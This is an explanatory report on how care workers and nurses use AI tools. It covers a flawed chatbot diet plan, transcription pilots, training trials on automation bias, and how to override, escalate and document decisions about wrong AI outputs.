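After the stroke, a speech and language therapist, whose profession also assesses swallowing, recommended "minced and moist" food for George. This is level 5 on an international scale of food and drink textures that runs from 0 to 7. Food at this level must be soft and moist, with lumps no wider than about 4 millimetres for an adult. Toast doesn't meet that description even without its crusts, and George could choke on it. Leela hadn't typed the therapist's recommendation into the chatbot. People also use the word "soft" for both a banana and a slice of bread.

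The advice to sit upright is sensible, which makes the rest of the plan look more trustworthy than it is.

Leela can notice several warning signs without clinical training. The kitchen sends George's meals minced and in gravy, and the staff never give him toast. Last week he coughed on a biscuit a visitor brought. He sometimes keeps food in his left cheek, and his voice sounds wet after he drinks. She also never mentioned eggs, bananas or crusts to the chatbot, so those details can't have come from his record. Any of this is reason enough to doubt the plan and not use it, even if she doesn't know which texture is right for him.

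She can't be expected to know what size of lump George can swallow, whether his tea needs thickener, or whether last year's recommendation still suits him. She can't be sure from watching him eat, because food and drink can enter the airway without making a person cough. She also shouldn't choose puréed food as a precaution, because he may dislike it and eat less, and only a proper assessment can show whether he needs it.

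Leela should first ask the nurse on duty, or the senior care worker or manager if the home has no nurses, to find the therapist's written recommendation. She can then copy its exact words into the plan. If nobody can find it, or George is coughing more than usual, the nurse or manager should ask his GP or the speech and language therapy service what he can safely have in the meantime. In a private home, Leela would phone her supervisor and hold back the toast until she had an answer. If George were choking, she would start first aid and call for emergency help.

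A chatbot could still help her set out the recommendation clearly, as long as she gives it the therapist's words without George's name. It might change "minced and moist" to "soft", but she would have the original to compare it with.

The Department of Health and Social Care says there is limited evidence that generative AI can create truly personalised care plans, and it requires a member of care staff to review any AI-written plan for accuracy. Leela, a member of care staff, can review what George likes and what the kitchen serves him, but someone else needs to review the texture of his food. For the review to work, the provider has to decide who checks each part of the plan.

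### AI transcription tools in social care

Much of the attention to AI transcription in social care focuses on social workers. Councils have tested tools that record conversations and draft assessments, such as Beam's Magic Notes and Microsoft's Copilot. The government promotes figures from one of these pilots, in Swindon Borough Council's adult social care.

| Measure in the Swindon pilot | Before | With the AI tool |
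|---|---|---|
| Average assessment conversation | 1.5 hours | 30 minutes |
| Writing up an assessment | 4 hours | 1.5 hours |

The Department of Health and Social Care also reports a 63% reduction in administrative time. Going from 4 hours to 1.5 is a cut of 62.5%, so the 63% figure may describe the writing-up time alone. The department says the tool particularly helped staff with visual impairments and those whose first language isn't English. But the figures come from a press release promoting AI, and it doesn't include the number of assessments, a comparison group or a count of errors.

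Shorter conversations are a less clear benefit, because a social worker who spends an hour less with someone has less time to notice things like how he gets out of his chair. She then has less evidence of her own when she checks the draft. BASW recommended that social workers keep taking notes and watching for non-verbal cues even when software records what is said.

Checking would take only a small part of the time saved in Swindon. At the speaking speed in Nolan and Burke's simulated consultations, a 30-minute conversation produces about 4,800 words, which take about 20 minutes to read. A social worker who read the entire transcript would still save more than two of the 2.5 hours she had saved on writing. The Swindon result is a poor guide for home care workers, who write short visit notes and so have much less time to save. BASW has also warned social workers that checking and correcting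 text may take longer than they expect.

Lacey reports that time savings are easier to demonstrate than effects on wellbeing or fairness. Contributors wanted councils to monitor the accuracy of transcripts and summaries separately. Software can transcribe every word correctly and still summarise the conversation wrongly. If a woman says "I manage" and the software summarises this as "is independent with washing", it has added an inference, and the social worker may never have asked about washing. Contributors worried that such inferences could shape a professional's analysis even if the professional signs the final record.

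Claims about other care technology need the same caution. The Department of Health and Social Care guidance links to a case study in which a care home reports 84% fewer falls with a lamp that contains an AI sensor. A home that buys such a lamp after an unusually bad period would probably have fewer falls afterwards anyway, so a result from one home can't show how much the lamp contributed. The government says Peterborough council's AI assistant, Hey Geraldine, has answered over 1,200 staff questions and saved about 15 minutes each time, but these figures don't show how many answers were right.

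Better evidence may come from government-funded evaluations of care technology, including AI. In an answer to Parliament reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Social Services*, the government said it would publish the findings and described the emerging evidence as positive. Until the evaluations are published, nobody outside the projects can judge whether or how they measured errors.

### What the guidance asks of workers

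Guidance has come quickly from many sources, although Lobont (2026) noted in March, in *Clear the fog*, that adult social care lacked an overarching strategy of its own. Social Care Wales published its *AI guide for social care in Wales* (2025) early and later added posters and a training video. The Scottish Social Services Council, which regulates care staff, adapted the Welsh text for its *Five key principles for the responsible use of AI* (2026).

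| Source | What it asks of staff |
|---|---|
| Careworkers' Charity | Get written permission, keep personal data out of chatbots, verify information before acting on it |
| Social Care Wales | Check outputs for accuracy, protect private information, follow the employer's policies |
| SSSC | Check before acting, never use AI as the only source, report inaccuracies to a manager straight away |
| Department of Health and Social Care | Review AI-written care plans for accuracy |

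These bodies agree that staff must check AI outputs, but it is less clear how a worker with ten minutes and no access to the hospital letter should do so. Councils told Lacey they needed practical guidance on reviewing these outputs, and contributors asked what meaningful human oversight looks like in a busy workplace.

In Social Care Wales's training video, a worker called Morgan asks a chatbot for three gentle activities for older adults with different mobility needs. She uses her judgement to make each one fair for everybody, and asks for guidance if something doesn't feel right. This is a sensible use for a chatbot because Morgan can judge the activities herself. The same approach would be weaker for George's meals, because a plan for a "soft diet" may feel right to someone who has never seen the therapist's recommendation.

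Other official material is mainly for organisations and social workers. The Scottish Government's *Interim Guidance on the use of AI in health and social care* (2026) includes a summary of the laws and principles organisations should consider. The Northern Ireland Social Care Council (NISCC) page on AI directs social workers to the BASW and Welsh guidance. The Department for Education's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in social care* (2026), which two English government departments published in November, is non-statutory and primarily for councils, but its principles also apply to other care organisations. It comes with a quick guide for practitioners.

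Some of the English guidance could encourage over-reliance on AI. The Department of Health and Social Care describes AI sensor systems as able to "think independently", much like a human. In their own statement, the care workers gave their peers a more useful warning that a chatbot does not understand the world.

The sharpest disagreement is about who is responsible for a mistake. The care workers want employers to take full responsibility for any harm from AI if staff followed the correct procedures. SSSC tells workers that they, not the AI, are responsible for their actions and decisions. Joe Jedlowski, who runs Distinctive Living, similarly told Senior Housing News that people must take responsibility for the outcome of any work with their name on it. Making workers responsible gives them a reason to check. But Leela can't check what size of lump George can swallow, and blaming her for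 a mistake about that wouldn't make the next plan safer.

South Korea's government is developing round-the-clock AI care for older and disabled people, and counts 3.8 million people as potentially in need of care. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Korea's AI care rollout leaves accountability for missed crises unresolved* reports that if the AI misses warning signs in someone who lives alone, the fault could lie with the developer, the operator or the care workers who failed to respond. The project's published request for proposals doesn't divide legal liability among them. The government plans ethics guidelines for 2027 and, for 2028, a centre to monitor the system's errors.

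## What training helps staff to catch wrong outputs?

Nobody seems to have compared trained and untrained nurses or care workers to see who catches more wrong AI outputs. The closest evidence comes from doctors, who were misled by planted errors even though they had all taken an AI course. Indirect evidence supports some elements of a good training session, and an employer could test the others at little cost.

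Many working nurses have had no AI training. *Clinical nurses as digital guardians* (Yu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nurses at two hospitals in Nantong, China, in August and September 2025. *The association between AI dependence, AI literacy, and critical thinking ability* (Cui and Zhang, 2026) surveyed nursing interns, who are students on hospital placements, in the Chinese province of Hunan a few months later. *Artificial Intelligence Legal Literacy and Procedure-Concordant Use of an AI-Enabled Early-Warning System* (Tănase, Mureșan and colleagues, 2026) used attendance records from a Romanian hospital's training register.

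| Study | Country | Sample | Had AI training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | China | 460 nurses | 12.6% |
| Tănase and colleagues | Romania | 87 nurses who respond to AI alerts | 42.5% |
| Cui and Zhang | China | 517 nursing interns | 69.6% |

None of these samples is nationally representative. The Romanian hospital lets only a few nurses on each ward document responses to alerts, usually shift coordinators and senior staff, so their colleagues may well have had less training. The high figure for interns suggests that students are taught about AI before working nurses are. A new nurse may therefore know more about language models than her supervisor but much less about patients. No comparable figure seems to exist for care workers.

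Staff want training. For *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, Abu Assab, Al Bahar and colleagues (2026) interviewed 22 health professionals, including nurses, and concluded that staff need to learn how to assess AI outputs and avoid over-relying on them.

### What studies of training measure

Training can change how staff feel about AI, what they know about it, or how many wrong outputs they catch. Only catching more wrong outputs protects patients directly, and researchers measure this least often.

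Studies most often assess training with questionnaires about attitudes and confidence. In the Nantong survey, the 58 nurses with AI training scored 134 on "digital resilience", their self-rated ability to adapt to digital change, compared with 121 for the others, on a scale from 39 to 195. The gap shrank to about 2.4 points after Yu and colleagues accounted for income, night shifts, AI literacy and other differences. Adjusting for AI literacy may hide some of the effect of training, because training could work by improving it. Even the full gap would show only that trained nurses rate their own abilities more highly.

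In other studies, students apply what they know. For *Using chatgpt to enhance student learning*, Elliott, Williams and colleagues (2025) put a clinical question to ChatGPT and had nursing students criticise the answer using research they had found themselves. Most students completed the task well, and their feedback suggested that they better understood how to use published evidence. The exercise is useful because it makes students check the answer against other sources. But the students knew they had to find fault, whereas a nurse reading a chatbot's answer at work gets no such instruction. The study doesn't show whether the students would later notice errors without being asked to look for them.

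The third kind of outcome requires a test of what people do with an output. Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, came close to such a test with 185 medical students who had not yet started their main clinical placements. The students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then ranked the possible diagnoses in a case. After consulting a chatbot, they ranked the diagnoses again and rated how much it had influenced them.

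The chatbot helped on balance. Accuracy rose for 65 students and fell for 26, with the largest gains among those who had started out weakest. Students whose accuracy changed in either direction rated the chatbot as more influential than did those whose accuracy stayed the same. They could apparently tell that it had changed their minds, but not whether the change was for the better. A feedback form asking staff whether AI helped them would therefore be a poor way to evaluate a course. Hayden and colleagues had no group that skipped the lecture, so nobody knows whether more students would have got worse without the lecture.

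### Doctors with 20 hours of AI training

In the summer of 2025, Ihsan Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and his colleagues ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically.

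Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-4o, conventional resources, or both. Half of the doctors had access to error-free suggestions for all six cases. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the suggestions for three cases. According to the trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, the errors were subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them.

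| Outcome | Error-free suggestions | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points |
| Accuracy of the top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points |

The trial was small, but chance is very unlikely to explain either difference. The true loss in the reasoning score could plausibly be about 8 to 20 points.

The averages probably understate how much a wrong suggestion lowers scores, because they appear to cover all six cases and only three contained errors. If the whole loss occurred in those three cases, the reasoning score fell by about 28 points in them. NEJM Clinician reports that only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some doctors in the group with planted errors may never have seen the errors.

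The trial can't show whether the course worked, because doctors in both groups had taken it. It compared only the effects of wrong and right suggestions. If untrained doctors would have lost 25 points when they got the flawed suggestions, rather than the 14 these doctors lost, the course prevented nearly half of the loss. If untrained doctors would also have lost 14, it prevented none. To find out, researchers would have to give the same flawed suggestions to doctors who had not taken the course. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a related trial with 60 doctors, also recruited only people with AI training.

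The trial shows that a large problem can remain after 20 hours of training that included critical evaluation, and few nurses are likely to get nearly that much.

### A warning light beside the advice

A prompt, or nudge, at the moment of decision might help doctors who are still open to wrong advice after a course. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 72 doctors who had already taken AI training. Each doctor assessed six cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. The researchers randomly assigned doctors to see the suggestions alone or with a nudge.

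The nudge combined a general reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes with a rating of the particular suggestion. The reminder was a line above the suggestion giving ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests. The rating was shown as a number and a traffic light. According to the trial's registry entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, three language models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating for the suggestion. The light was red if the average rating was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%.

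Doctors who saw the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 13.9. According to a copy of the registry entry on Syfrah (2026), a doctor could earn 18 points for the most accurate top diagnosis and 9 for a reasonable one. Each plausible alternative, correct supporting or opposing finding and suitable next step earned 1 point or less. The score therefore depends heavily on getting the diagnosis right and doesn't directly record whether the doctor noticed the planted error.

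The two trials used different versions of ChatGPT and different groups of doctors, so comparing the 7.6 points gained here with the 14 lost in the 2025 trial can't establish how much of the damage the nudge makes up for. All the doctors in the nudge group saw both components, so it isn't clear which one helped.

The abstract does not report a separate result for the three cases with correct advice. This matters because a warning can make people reject good suggestions as well as bad ones. Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 90% and the three models rate a correct suggestion at 95%, 90% and 80%. The average is about 88%, which is below 90%, so the doctor sees a red light beside correct advice.

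Some invented figures show why this matters. If the nudge raised scores by 20 points in the flawed cases and lowered them by 5 in the correct ones, the average gain over three cases of each kind would be 7.5 points, almost exactly what the trial found. But if the software were wrong in only 5 cases out of 100, the same nudge would lower the average score by nearly 4 points (0.05 × 20 − 0.95 × 5 = −3.75).

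The warning light may also catch errors that researchers plant more easily than errors a model makes by itself. GPT-5.1, one of the three raters, had a fair chance of spotting a mistake that somebody had inserted into its answer, but it might rate its own mistake as highly as everything else.

### What may carry over to nurses

The two trials are good evidence that people who know about the weaknesses of language models can still be misled by them, and there is no obvious reason why nurses would be different. In the Ohio State experiment, misleading predictions also harmed the judgement of nursing students and a few nurses.

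The effect may not be the same size for nurses. The doctors were making diagnoses, which they are trained to do, and had about 12 minutes per case. A nurse who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar drug during a medication round knows less about the subject and has less time, so she might do worse. But she might do better with a patient in front of her, because she has evidence that the written cases lacked.

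Doctors in the trials also chose whether to open the suggestions, whereas sepsis alerts appear without staff requesting them. The nearest equivalent to the accuracy reminder would be a line on the alert such as "About three in ten of these alerts on this ward are right." Staff could easily understand that, and the hospital could calculate the figure from its own records. The idea is untested, however, and showing uncertainty made little difference in the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed.

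Training in the clinical subject may help nurses catch wrong outputs more than training about AI does. In the 2024 wound study, staff with a wound care certificate followed less of the wrong advice than colleagues without one. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so the certificate may not explain the whole difference. But Sánchez also notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic failure about as much as biased thinking does, and that interventions aimed only at biased thinking have had inconsistent results. A course that warns nurses about automation bias but doesn't teach them more about wounds would leave those gaps in place.

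### An audit of nurses' records in Romania

Tănase and colleagues studied what working nurses did, though they mostly measured record-keeping. At a university hospital in western Romania, software continuously scores adult inpatients and alerts the ward when someone seems to be deteriorating. Two auditors examined how each of 87 nurses responded to ten alerts.

To pass, a nurse had to document that she had verified the output before acting on it, and record which tool and version produced it. If the output changed the care plan, she had to note that the patient knew AI had contributed. She also had to report implausible outputs through the incident system. The hospital's monitoring had to show that no identifiable patient data had gone to an unapproved AI tool.

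Half of the nurses met every criterion in all ten responses. Among those who had taken a course on AI governance and data protection, 70% did so, compared with 36% of the others. This standard was harsh, because a nurse with a 95% chance of getting each response right has only a 60% chance of getting all ten right.

The gap between trained and untrained nurses may not be due to the training, because nurses were not assigned to it at random. When the researchers weighted the two groups to make them more alike, trained nurses still had about twice the odds of passing. But the plausible range was from slightly lower odds to almost five times higher, so the course may have made no difference.

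Scores on a 24-question test of AI law and hospital policy were more strongly linked with passing. A score 10 points higher out of 100 was associated with about five times the odds of passing, such as an 84% chance rather than 50%. However, the nurses took the test after the period the auditors examined, so those who followed the procedure may have learned the rules by doing so. Conscientious people may also do well at both. Tănase and colleagues say their design can't establish cause.

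Only two of the requirements concern wrong outputs, and a nurse could meet both without catching a wrong output. A note that she verified the alert doesn't show how well she checked it. She had to report an output only if the alert had gone off while all the recorded vital signs were normal, or if her own notes described a mismatch. A nurse who missed a subtler error could still pass. The auditors also started from the log of alerts, so they couldn't assess what nurses did for patients who got worse without triggering an alert.

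The course lasted at least four hours and covered the European Union's AI Act, data protection and hospital policy. It may well improve records, but there is little reason to expect it to help a nurse recognise a score that is too low because nobody charted the patient's oxygen.

The hospital's follow-up for nurses who don't meet the standard looks more useful. They take a two-hour, case-based refresher and, within four weeks, review their own audited records with a colleague who acts as the ward's AI champion. The study didn't test whether this works, but an employer could adapt the format to errors in alerts and notes.

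### A session for ward nurses

A practical session might last 90 minutes and use 12 invented cases, all involving tools the ward already has. The trainer would spend the first ten minutes explaining what each tool predicts, which data it uses, and one piece of clinical knowledge the cases require, such as how an early pressure ulcer feels on dark skin.

The nurses then work through the cases, spending about five minutes on each. For every case, a nurse reads the facts and writes down her own judgement before seeing the AI output. She then decides whether to follow the output, correct it, reject it or ask somebody. If she changes her mind, both answers are on paper.

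Eight of the outputs are right and four are wrong. Real software should be wrong less often, and the trainer should say so, but a realistic error rate would leave staff hardly any errors to practise on. The errors should be of different kinds, such as an alert caused by a mistyped blood pressure, a low score for pressure ulcer risk for a man with red heels, and a handover summary that leaves out a blood result somebody still has to chase.

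The fourth should be a chatbot answer with a reference. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians and found that they were right 71% of the time unaided and 83% with a language model. When correct advice came with a citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted it 77% of the time, up from 34%. But when wrong advice came with a citation, physicians who had been right kept their answer only 35% of the time, down from 92%. Nurses therefore need to practise opening the reference and looking for the claim in it.

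After each case, the trainer gives the right answer and points out the fact that should have settled it. This explanation is probably essential, because Choudhury's participants kept accepting wrong advice even though they learned after each case whether the AI had been right.

The nurses spend the last 20 minutes in pairs. One plays a busy doctor or charge nurse who wants to follow the software, and the other practises disagreeing and giving her evidence, for example, "The score says low risk, but both his heels are red and he hasn't walked since the operation. I'm treating him as high risk." Many people find disagreeing harder than spotting the error, especially with someone senior. In a few cases, one nurse should instead play someone who wants to dismiss a correct alert, while the other persuades her to look at the patient first.

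About six weeks later, the nurses do 12 new cases without any teaching. Repeating the earlier cases would measure their memory of the answers. Half the group should start with one set and half with the other, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets isn't mistaken for progress.

| Part of the session | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Teaching the clinical subject | Moderate: staff with a wound certificate followed less wrong advice, but nobody randomised them |
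| Own judgement first | Moderate: it helped student teachers in a randomised experiment |
| Right and wrong outputs mixed | Needed to measure both kinds of mistake; its effect on learning is untested |
| Immediate feedback | Weak: telling people they were wrong didn't stop them accepting wrong advice |
| Practice in saying no | Untested with AI outputs |
| Retest after some weeks | Needed to see whether any gain lasts; none of the training studies here had one |

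Even forming their own judgement first doesn't guarantee that staff will catch a wrong output. In Hayden's study, all the students ranked their own diagnoses before they saw the chatbot's answer, but 26 still changed them for the worse.

### Scoring the session

The trainer should report over-reliance and under-reliance separately for each group of nurses. Suppose, for example, that a course mainly makes a group more suspicious of AI, and their answers change like this.

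| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs followed | 75% | 25% |
| Right outputs rejected | 12.5% | 50% |
| Errors per 100 outputs if the software is right 95% of the time | 16 | 49 |

If the nurses behaved the same way at work, they would make three times as many errors as before, because they would now reject half of a very large number of correct outputs. The harm would depend on which outputs they rejected, since ignoring a correct sepsis alert is usually worse than retyping an accurate sentence. If the trainer reported only the first row, readers would not see these extra errors and the course would look very successful.

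The scores are too imprecise for judging individual nurses. A nurse who normally follows half of the wrong outputs she sees has about a 31% chance of catching at least three of the session's four by luck. Managers who used the results in appraisals would mostly be rewarding luck, and would also give nurses a reason to reject any output that looked like a trap.

An employer with enough nurses can find out whether the session works by testing everybody, training a randomly chosen half, retesting everybody six weeks later and then training the rest. With 30 nurses in each half, if training reduced the share of wrong outputs that nurses followed from 50% to 30%, the difference would probably be distinguishable from chance, though a much smaller improvement would not. This would cost little more than training everyone at once and would provide the comparison that the Pakistani trials lack.

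### A short version for care workers

Care workers often have little time for training and may have to do it unpaid, so a shorter version of the training has to fit into a paid team meeting. Twenty minutes is enough to work through three invented notes.

One colleague plays the client in a short home visit and a team member plays the care worker, while the others watch. Everyone writes down the one or two things that the next worker most needs to know. They then read an AI-written note of the visit and mark anything in it that didn't happen and anything it leaves out. The trainer gives the answer straight away. To save time, the second and third notes can be based on short written descriptions instead of acted visits. One of the three notes should be entirely accurate, so that people also practise leaving a good note alone.

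At least one note should contain something that care workers can't judge, such as the texture of food for somebody who has trouble swallowing. The trainer should count it as a success when a worker correctly holds back and asks. To finish, each worker practises a phone call to the office: "I'm not following the plan for lunch because it says toast, and the kitchen sends his food minced. Can you find the therapist's letter?"

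Workers should be able to write their first notes in the language they are most comfortable using. Those who work alone can do the exercise by phone with a supervisor.

The trainer counts how many planted errors the team found and how many accurate sentences they wrongly changed, then repeats the exercise with new notes at a meeting a month or two later. Nobody has tested this version, and the evidence for its parts comes from people in other jobs. The main reasons to use it are that it is cheap and lets care workers practise checks they would have to make anyway.

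### Skills that fade when software does the work

A nurse can catch a wrong pressure ulcer score only if she can still assess the risk herself. Doctors' unaided detection of bowel growths fell after AI became routine, a warning that relying on AI may weaken such skills, though Sánchez classes the fall only as a signal that needs confirming.

Aviation has more experience with this problem. In 2014, Casner and colleagues tested pilots who had learned to fly by hand but had spent most of their careers in highly automated aircraft. Their hand-flying skills were rusty but largely intact. They had much more trouble keeping track of where they were and what came next, and recognising when instruments had failed. If nursing is similar, a nurse who relies on a monitor will still know how to take a blood pressure, but she may get worse at seeing that several slightly odd readings are related. She may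 not notice that this skill has declined, because her patients are still doing well with the software's help.

By contrast, Cui and Zhang's survey of nursing interns found that those who said they depended more on AI also rated their own critical thinking more highly, with a correlation of 0.60. Cui and Zhang suggest that AI may take over routine work and leave students more capacity for analysis. This is possible, but both ratings came from the same questionnaire, and people who tend to give high answers will do so on both scales. Interns who rely on AI may also overestimate how well they think without it. Only a test of their unaided skill could show whether those who depend more on AI think more critically, and Cui and Zhang warn against concluding that excessive dependence improves thinking.

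It is therefore plausible, but unproven, that regular practice without AI helps nurses maintain their skills. If the software were switched off on a live ward, staff could miss a deteriorating patient whom it would have flagged, so it is safer to leave alerts running and delay only the scores that aren't urgent. For example, a nurse could assess pressure ulcer risk herself for two patients on each shift, recording her answer before she opens the software's score. The training session teaches this same habit, which maintains her skill and reduces the software's influence on her judgement.

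Students need more practice without AI than experienced staff do, because they are still learning the skill. The weakest students in Hayden's study gained the most from the chatbot, but they also had the most left to learn. If a nursing school tests such students only with AI, their results may look good while their own ability hardly improves, so schools should test at least some skills without AI.

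Care workers who let software draft every note could similarly lose practice in deciding what matters about a visit. They could keep in practice by writing one note a week unaided, in whatever language comes easiest, which would take a few minutes.

Recording the first judgement also lets a ward check for itself whether skills are fading. If nurses' unaided ratings agree with a specialist's examination less often than they did last year, the ward has a reason to increase the practice, provided the patients in both years are similar and there are enough of them to compare.

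## When should staff override or escalate, and what must employers provide?

Adam Hart, the Nevada nurse, refused a colleague's order to give fluids to a woman with failing kidneys. By his account in Scientific American, the software had only flagged her for sepsis. The hospital's protocol required a set of tasks after such a flag, and the charge nurse told him to carry them out even after he warned that the fluid could end up in the patient's lungs. The physician who stepped in ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

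The hospital, which wouldn't discuss the case, said AI "supports, not supersedes" its teams' judgement. Nobody can know whether the fluids would have harmed the woman. Kidney failure doesn't rule out all fluid, and another doctor might have given a little and watched her breathing. The charge nurse also had good reason to hurry, because early treatment matters in sepsis. But Hart had a specific reason to expect harm, and by his account the only answer he got was that there had been an alert.

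Hart's refusal was an override, a decision to disregard or correct an AI output. The case also needed escalation, passing a concern to someone with the authority to act on it, because Hart couldn't prescribe dopamine. If the physician had been in another room, the woman's blood pressure would have stayed dangerously low while the two nurses argued.

### Three questions before following an output

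Staff can decide what to do about a doubtful output by asking how strong the evidence against it is, how bad each possible mistake would be, whether the next step can wait, and whether that step could be undone.

It helps to ask them about the step, such as giving the fluids, and not about the software.

The first two questions combine into a simple rule. Let q be the chance that the step is right for this person, given everything the nurse knows. Taking the step when it isn't needed does an amount of harm F, and missing it when it is needed does an amount M. The expected harm of taking the step is (1 − q) × F, and the expected harm of refusing it is q × M. Taking the step is therefore better when

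q > F / (F + M)

The formula is useful because it shows why the same doubt can justify refusing one step but not another, even though harm has no natural unit and nobody will do this calculation at a bedside.

Suppose a nurse gets a sepsis alert about a woman who has just walked back from the bathroom. About 30% of the ward's alerts are right, but she looks well and the walk explains her fast pulse, so the nurse estimates a 5% chance of sepsis. Say that missing a case of sepsis does 50 units of harm.

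| Step | Harm if unneeded | Worth taking if the chance is above | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the observations | 1 | 1/51, or 2% | Do it now |
| Start treatment | 10 | 10/60, or 17% | Hold it |

The nurse should withhold the treatment until the woman has rested for ten minutes, then repeat the observations. If the woman's pulse is still fast, the walk no longer explains it, and the nurse needs to call a doctor.

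She can take those ten minutes because the woman looks well. Hart's patient couldn't wait, and fluid is hard to remove from someone whose kidneys don't work. When a step is both urgent and hard to undo, a nurse should get someone who can prescribe to the bedside at once rather than try to decide alone.

The same questions apply when the system gives no alert, but they are easier to get wrong because following the system then means doing nothing. Suppose a man has a low risk score, but he is newly confused and his skin is clammy. The nurse thinks there is a one in five chance that he is deteriorating. Calling the doctor takes ten minutes of two people's time, and the man could die if they miss a deterioration, so she should call even if she thinks the chance is one in fifty. Software rarely has a button for overriding a missing alert, so she uses the ward's ordinary route for a patient who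 is getting worse. If the doctor objects that the score is low, she can say that the man became confused after the last update.

Care workers often have conclusive evidence that an AI-written note is wrong. Amina, the home care worker whose AI-written note recorded a skin check, knows that nobody looked at Doris's heels. She can delete the sentence in seconds before she saves the note. Once she has saved it, the next worker may already have relied on it, so she has to correct the record without hiding the original entry and phone whoever is due to visit next.

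A care worker who only suspects an error, such as a dose that looks too high, should ask before changing anything. They should phone straight away rather than at the end of their round, because waiting for the answer can also do harm. A late paracetamol tablet rarely matters, but a late dose of Parkinson's medicine can leave a person unable to move.

In each of these cases, staff who reject the output still have to deal with the problem it was about. They need to decide what to do instead, whom to tell and when to check again.

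### Correcting, overriding, asking and reporting

Staff can respond to a misleading output in four ways, and each deals with a different problem.

| Response | What it deals with | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the output | A wrong text or entry | Delete a skin check that nobody made |
| Override the output | A wrong step, now | Hold the fluids |
| Ask a senior colleague | What this person needs | Get a doctor to decide how to raise her blood pressure |
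| Report the tool | The next person it could harm | Tell the tool's named contact that it invents skin checks |

Correcting Doris's note protects her, but the same tool may have added a made-up skin check to another client's note that morning. Reporting can help protect other people, but an incident form may go unread until next week, which is too late for a patient whose blood pressure is falling now.

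Staff can't report every false alert, but they can use the software's log to count them. An output is worth reporting if it could have caused serious harm, even if somebody caught it. Small errors that keep recurring are also worth reporting, as are errors that seem to affect one group of people more than others.

The request to a senior colleague should include the facts, the worry and what the nurse wants done. In Hart's position, a nurse might say, "Her blood pressure is very low and the protocol says fluids, but she's on dialysis. I'm worried they'll go to her lungs. Can you come now and decide how to treat her?" This is harder to dismiss than "I don't agree with the alert", because it gives the listener a fact to address and a decision to make.

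A charge nurse who listens to a nurse's concern and still disagrees may be right. If the step would do little harm, the nurse can go along with it and record her concern. If she believes it would do serious, irreversible harm, she should say plainly that she won't carry it out herself, stay with the patient and call the next person in the chain of command. Employers need to decide in advance who that person is.

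### What to write down

A record of an override should let the next person on shift understand the decision without having been there. For the woman who had just walked to the bathroom, the nurse could write:

> 14:10 Sepsis alert. Mrs Hall had just walked to the bathroom. Pulse 108, then 84 after ten minutes' rest. Temperature 36.8, breathing 16 a minute, talking normally. I haven't started the sepsis protocol. I told Dr Evans at 14:25 and she agreed. I'll repeat the observations at 15:00, and call her sooner if Mrs Hall becomes confused or her pulse goes over 100 at rest.

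The nurse records her evidence and the signs that would change her mind. She doesn't write that the alert was wrong, because at 14:25 she can't know that. If Mrs Hall turns out to have sepsis, the entry shows that the nurse made a reasonable decision and kept watching her.

A care worker's entry can be shorter:

> 07:40 Under the plan, one person can help Mrs Khan to stand. She has needed two since her fall on Monday. Ben and I helped her together. I told Ruth, the senior on duty, at 08:00, and she is changing the plan this morning.

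A report about a tool goes to someone who has never met the patient, so it should describe the fault in a way that person can test:

> On 3 March at 14:10, the deterioration tool gave a patient a low score while he was on oxygen through a mask. Nobody had filled in the oxygen entry. I called the doctor, who moved him to intensive care. This has happened twice on our ward this month. Please check whether the tool scores a blank entry as if the patient were breathing ordinary air. I have attached the score.

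The writer admits that staff had left the entry blank. Some people will omit a detail like this if they expect to be blamed for it, and the hospital will then look for the fault in the wrong place.

### What stops staff from overriding

Some nurses can't override AI outputs in the software they use. In a survey of nurses reported by Advisory Board (2024), 40% of those whose workplaces used automated predictions of outcomes, complications or discharge needs couldn't change the scores to reflect their own judgement. Where devices captured images and sounds from patients, 29% couldn't change the resulting assessments, such as pain scores. Of the nurses asked about automated handover reports, 48% said the reports didn't match their own assessment of the patient.

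A hospital can lock a calculated score and still let the nurse enter her own rating beside it, where the next shift will see both. Locking the score is reasonable, because if nurses overwrite it, nobody can check later how accurate the software was. But if a locked pain score is wrong and the nurse has nowhere to enter her own, the record will contain only the wrong one.

Hierarchy makes it harder for staff to override AI outputs, even when the software allows it. Hart's objection was about the patient's kidneys, but according to Scientific American it landed "as defiance". A student, an agency worker or an unregistered care worker would probably find it harder to refuse than Hart, a nurse with years of experience, did.

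People well above that level also worry about the consequences of speaking up. One expert told the magazine that unvalidated tools make clinicians mistrustful, but would speak only anonymously because they were worried about professional repercussions.

Protocols make this fear worse because they cover only one of the two possible mistakes. A nurse who gives fluids after an alert and harms the patient has followed the rules, but if she withholds them and turns out to be wrong, she has broken a rule by her own decision, and it is recorded under her name. Even if the two mistakes are equally likely and equally harmful, she has a strong personal reason to prefer the one the protocol covers.

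Paperwork can have the same effect. If accepting an alert takes one click and dismissing it takes a two-minute form, a nurse who dismisses 15 alerts in a shift spends half an hour on forms. She may soon start accepting alerts on the screen but ignoring them at the bedside, and the hospital's records will then wrongly show that she followed them.

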